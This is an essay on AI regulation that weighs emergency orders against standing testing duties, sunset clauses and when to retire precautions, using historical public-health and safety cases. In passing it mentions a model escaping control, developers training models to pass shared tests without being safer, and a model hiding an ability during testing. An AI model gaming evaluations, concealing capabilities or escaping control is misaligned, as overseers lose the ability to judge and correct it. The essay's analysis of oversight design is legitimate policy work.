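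In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), the political writer Michael Lind opposes comprehensive new AI regulation. He argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough, and that governments should regulate AI separately in medicine, commerce and other fields. The comparison in his title is misleading if it means the alarm over Covid was false, because most pandemic restrictions ended after vaccines and past infection had made the disease less deadly. His warning against rushed rules has better support, for example from the seat-belt interlock, which was barely tested. But existing law mostly punishes harm after it happens, which would be too late for the worst harms.

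Other critics fear that an indefinite ban on advanced AI would require a permanent world police. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, takes this problem seriously in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a leading developer paused, someone with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half.

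Carlsmith thinks that international limits on computing could work for at least a few years but doubts that they would last for decades. He writes that the surveillance needed to be sure nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI methods would be "extremely scary". Many countries have nonetheless banned human cloning for decades without a world police force, though cloning is far less profitable than AI. His objection is strong against a lasting worldwide ban on research but much weaker against a requirement to test models that companies sell openly.

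### Design choices drawn from the cases

A government that wants an AI precaution to last should probably place the duty on as few organisations as possible. New York could check milk plants far more easily than 44,000 farms. This is fairly good evidence because certified and pasteurized milk competed in the same cities, although pasteurizing also saved dealers money.

In AI, the few organisations are the frontier developers and their chip suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the key machines needed to produce them, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also on Yudkowsky and Soares's website. Even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replace this supply chain. The most likely failure is that better methods let people train dangerous models on fewer or older chips,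 making control of the newest chips less useful.

Shared tools could make AI safety measures less burdensome. Geneva's bedside alcohol rub is only moderate evidence for this, because the hospitals gave staff feedback at the same time. A public body could maintain tests and monitoring software that every developer could use for free. Developers might then drop their own stricter tests, much as Brazilian hospital staff used rub in place of soap. Developers might also train models to pass the shared tests without making the models safer, so the public body would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often.

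Companies will defend a rule that is worth money to them. American carmakers persuaded legislatures that had earlier rejected seat-belt laws to pass them. This is good evidence that a commercial incentive can get a law passed, but weaker evidence about what makes the law last.

Governments could buy AI only from developers that pass outside tests. Courts could also make developers pay for damage, which would give insurers a reason to charge careful companies less. But many of the seat-belt laws that carmakers won were weak, and AI developers would likewise have reason to seek the easiest test that earns the reward. A developer also can't pay more than it owns. Damage on the scale Amodei fears could bankrupt it and leave most victims unpaid, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to prevent the rarest and largest disasters.

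Checking should continue indefinitely. The hospital units that stopped tracking their staff ended up worse than they began, though other problems in those units may explain part of the drop. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Over several years, such people may come to share the company's view of its problems or hope for a job there, and rotating them regularly would help prevent this.

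The checkers also need money that does not depend on a yearly vote. Malaria resurgences that followed budget cuts support this, though that evidence comes only from programmes that failed. A fee on developers could pay for AI testing, but a handful of companies would pay nearly all of it and could press legislators to reduce it. Testers might also hesitate to block a model if its release brought in a fee. Charging each developer a share of its yearly revenue avoids this second problem, because the developer owes the money whether or not its model passes.

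The evidence is strongest for an outside enforcer. After Congress dropped only the helmet penalty, states weakened their helmet laws but not their belt laws. This is not conclusive, because motorcyclists had lobbied for the change. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning.

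Government enforcement is the obvious alternative to self-regulation, but a government may reverse its policy, as Congress did twice on helmets. A second enforcer with its own interests would make enforcement more secure. Lind, who is sceptical of self-regulation, concedes that the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is one of the few good precedents from a dangerous field. No enforcer of either kind has authority over both American and Chinese developers.

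Publishing reports of near misses could keep the danger visible without a disaster. Glasgow's rush for smallpox vaccination in 1901 is strong evidence that visible harm creates demand for protection. But people there were reacting to an epidemic, and reports of near misses may move the public much less. Companies also have reason to hide incidents that could lead to lawsuits, as California alleges OpenAI did. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

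Finally, regulators should avoid an early requirement so unpopular that similar measures are banned along with it. Because of the backlash against the seat-belt interlock, regulators also lost the power to require the longer buzzer. This is only one case, but the letters to Congress are strong evidence that the backlash was the cause.

A rule that made ordinary users prove their identity before every conversation with an AI model might provoke a similar reaction, as might long interruptions to a service that businesses depend on. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Regulators could also err in the other direction and require too little to prevent a disaster.

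### A testing duty through ten quiet years

American policy on testing new models was unsettled in 2026. In May the government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). By August it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not say what it contained (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). In September six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

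Suppose a government responds to another escape by first issuing an emergency order that gives outside testers thirty days with every new frontier model before its release. The order lists the required tests, uses emergency funding and expires after six months unless officials renew it.

Alternatively, the legislature passes a duty with the same thirty days but no end date. Developers pay for the testing through a fee. An agency updates the tests and the definition of a frontier model every year and publishes the results. Every three years, independent reviewers recommend whether to keep, change or end the duty, but it stays in force unless legislators vote otherwise. The table compares how each version might fare over ten years without a serious incident.

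| Year | Emergency order | Standing duty with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials renew it easily while people remember the escape | The agency hires testers and publishes its first results |
| 3 | The listed tests no longer match what new models can do | Reviewers drop several useless tests and propose new ones |
| 5 | A foreign rival releases a better model, and developers ask officials to let the order lapse | Developers make the same complaint but need a majority to change the law, and win only a shorter test for minor updates |
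| 7 | Good testers have left for jobs that last longer than six months | Testers have found nothing alarming for years and start approving models routinely |
| 10 | The order has lapsed, perhaps without anyone voting against it | The duty is still in force but may have become a formality |

The number of decisions matters even if each one is likely to go well. A six-month order needs nineteen renewals to last ten years. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, the order has a 38 percent chance of lasting the decade. The standing duty faces three reviews in that time, and if it has a 95 percent chance of surviving each one, it has an 86 percent chance of lasting the decade.

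These odds are invented, and real renewals are not independent. Officials may get used to renewing a measure, as legislators have often done with anti-terrorism powers. But a testing order burdens wealthy companies that can lobby at every renewal, so officials are less likely to renew it out of habit.

The standing duty would need protection against becoming an empty routine. The agency could occasionally send testers, without warning them, a model in which engineers had planted a dangerous flaw, and publish how often the testers found it. The Brazilian hospital's secret observers served a similar purpose by recording what staff did when nobody seemed to be checking.

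An emergency order is still faster, so the best approach may be to issue one at once and replace it with a standing duty before the first or second renewal, while legislators remember why they wanted it. Parliament financed London's sewers while the need was fresh in members' minds. Legislators could set the duty, the funding and the right of appeal, and let the agency write the tests, so that hasty technical choices aren't written into law.

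### The case against permanence

Technical rules can become obsolete within a few years, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. As computing became cheaper, a developer could have trained an equally powerful model for less than $100 million and escaped the law.

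A limit based on computing power alone also goes out of date. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer in ten years can match today's model with about 1/33,000 as much. If it halves every fourteen months, the slow end of the estimate Carlsmith cites, the developer needs about 1/380 as much. Neither pace is certain to continue for a decade, but a limit that nobody updates will probably miss many of the models it should cover.

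Lasting rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. Outside testing takes a larger share of a small developer's income than of a large one's, and large companies have more chances to influence the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others met officials at the White House in August 2026, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) later reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy.

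This objection is a problem for anyone who wants a precaution to last, because the established companies that benefit from a rule are also the most likely to defend it, as large dairies defend pasteurization. Charging fees in proportion to revenue and testing only the most capable models would make the rule less unfair, but would also give large developers less reason to support it.

The most serious objection is that an official who can block a model could abuse that power to punish a company for its politics or to favour a rival. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the government's controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Officials argued that encryption would help criminals, and they opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.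 But governments do not always give up such powers. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

Carlsmith suggests separating the people who approve a technology from those who build it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't make them, so its power to refuse certification does not also give it control of an airline. A domestic AI regulator could work the same way. An international one would have more trouble, because its inspectors would need to see each country's most valuable secrets, and a rival government might have recruited some of the inspectors. Even with a domestic regulator, a company can properly challenge a decision only if the criteria are public, and the American framework's criteria were not.

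### Sunset clauses or standing review

These objections call for different remedies. A sunset clause suits powers that officials might abuse and burdens that fall heavily on the general public. The power to suspend a model that millions of people use should probably lapse within months unless elected officials vote to keep it. Carlsmith also lists sunset clauses as one way to stop an international AI body from becoming entrenched.

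If a testing duty had the same clause and expired unless renewed, its opponents would have the advantage. The people the duty protects do not know who they are, while the companies that pay for it will always know when the renewal is due. With a review that leaves the duty in force, the public stays protected if legislators do nothing. However, legislators can also ignore a good recommendation to end or change the duty. To address this, the law could require the agency to answer each recommendation within six months and the legislature to vote on any that the agency rejected.

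Legislators could also put the expiry date on each test and leave the duty to test permanent. A test would lapse after two years unless the agency showed that it still distinguished safer models from more dangerous ones. An obsolete test would then end without developers having to mount a campaign that could put the rest of the system at risk. Such a provision could have ended America's ineffective rule on seat-belt buzzers.

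### When to retire a measure

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a measure can end. If the chance of a disaster is the same every year, p, then the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 26 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a decade without a disaster therefore rules out only a yearly risk above about 26 percent, which is far higher than anyone should accept. And because the precaution was in force during those years, they don't measure the risk without it.

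A better test for ending a measure is whether the danger would stay low without it. Malaria spraying can end safely where housing has improved enough to keep the disease from spreading. Similarly, AI developers might drop a filter on biological questions if companies everywhere screened orders for dangerous DNA and health agencies could contain an outbreak quickly. Some restrictions on AI could be lifted this way, but only after such defenses are in place.

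Competent people should also have searched hard for the danger, as search teams did for smallpox. For example, AI testers could spend two years trying to get dangerous help from a model. Their failure to get it would count as evidence only if they had also caught most of the flaws the agency planted. It would still be weaker evidence than an unsuccessful search for smallpox, because a smallpox rash is hard to hide, whereas a model may be able to hide an ability during a test.

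Before replacing an old precaution with a new one, developers should run the two alongside each other for a while and compare what each catches. They could then withdraw the old one from the least capable models first. Such a trial withdrawal makes sense only if they can reverse it. Uganda could resume spraying when malaria returned, but a developer cannot take back model weights it has published.

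Regulators should keep the means to restart a measure, as governments kept smallpox vaccine after they stopped using it. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) argues that governments can preserve the option of restraining AI at fairly small cost if they act soon. Fortune reported that in July 2026 AI workers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. Ending a pause or relaxing a test would be less risky if such tools were ready.

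Whoever carries the burden of a safety measure should not make the final decision about whether to keep it. Anthropic may have been right that pausing alone would achieve little, but it was also the company that would have had to pause. An independent agency would be better placed to judge, provided it also has to consider the burden of keeping the measure.

A safety measure can do a lot of harm if it delays useful AI. Carlsmith warns against demanding proof of complete safety before a pause ends. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of some other catastrophe that could end civilisation. On these figures, pausing for another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today.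 He thinks safety research could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

A pause should therefore end once it no longer adds enough safety to justify it, and particular tests should end when they stop being informative. The duties to test new models and report incidents are much less burdensome, and they are needed again with each more capable model. These duties should stay at least until developers stop making models more capable, or find a way to make models safe that an inspector can check as easily as the temperature in a milk plant.
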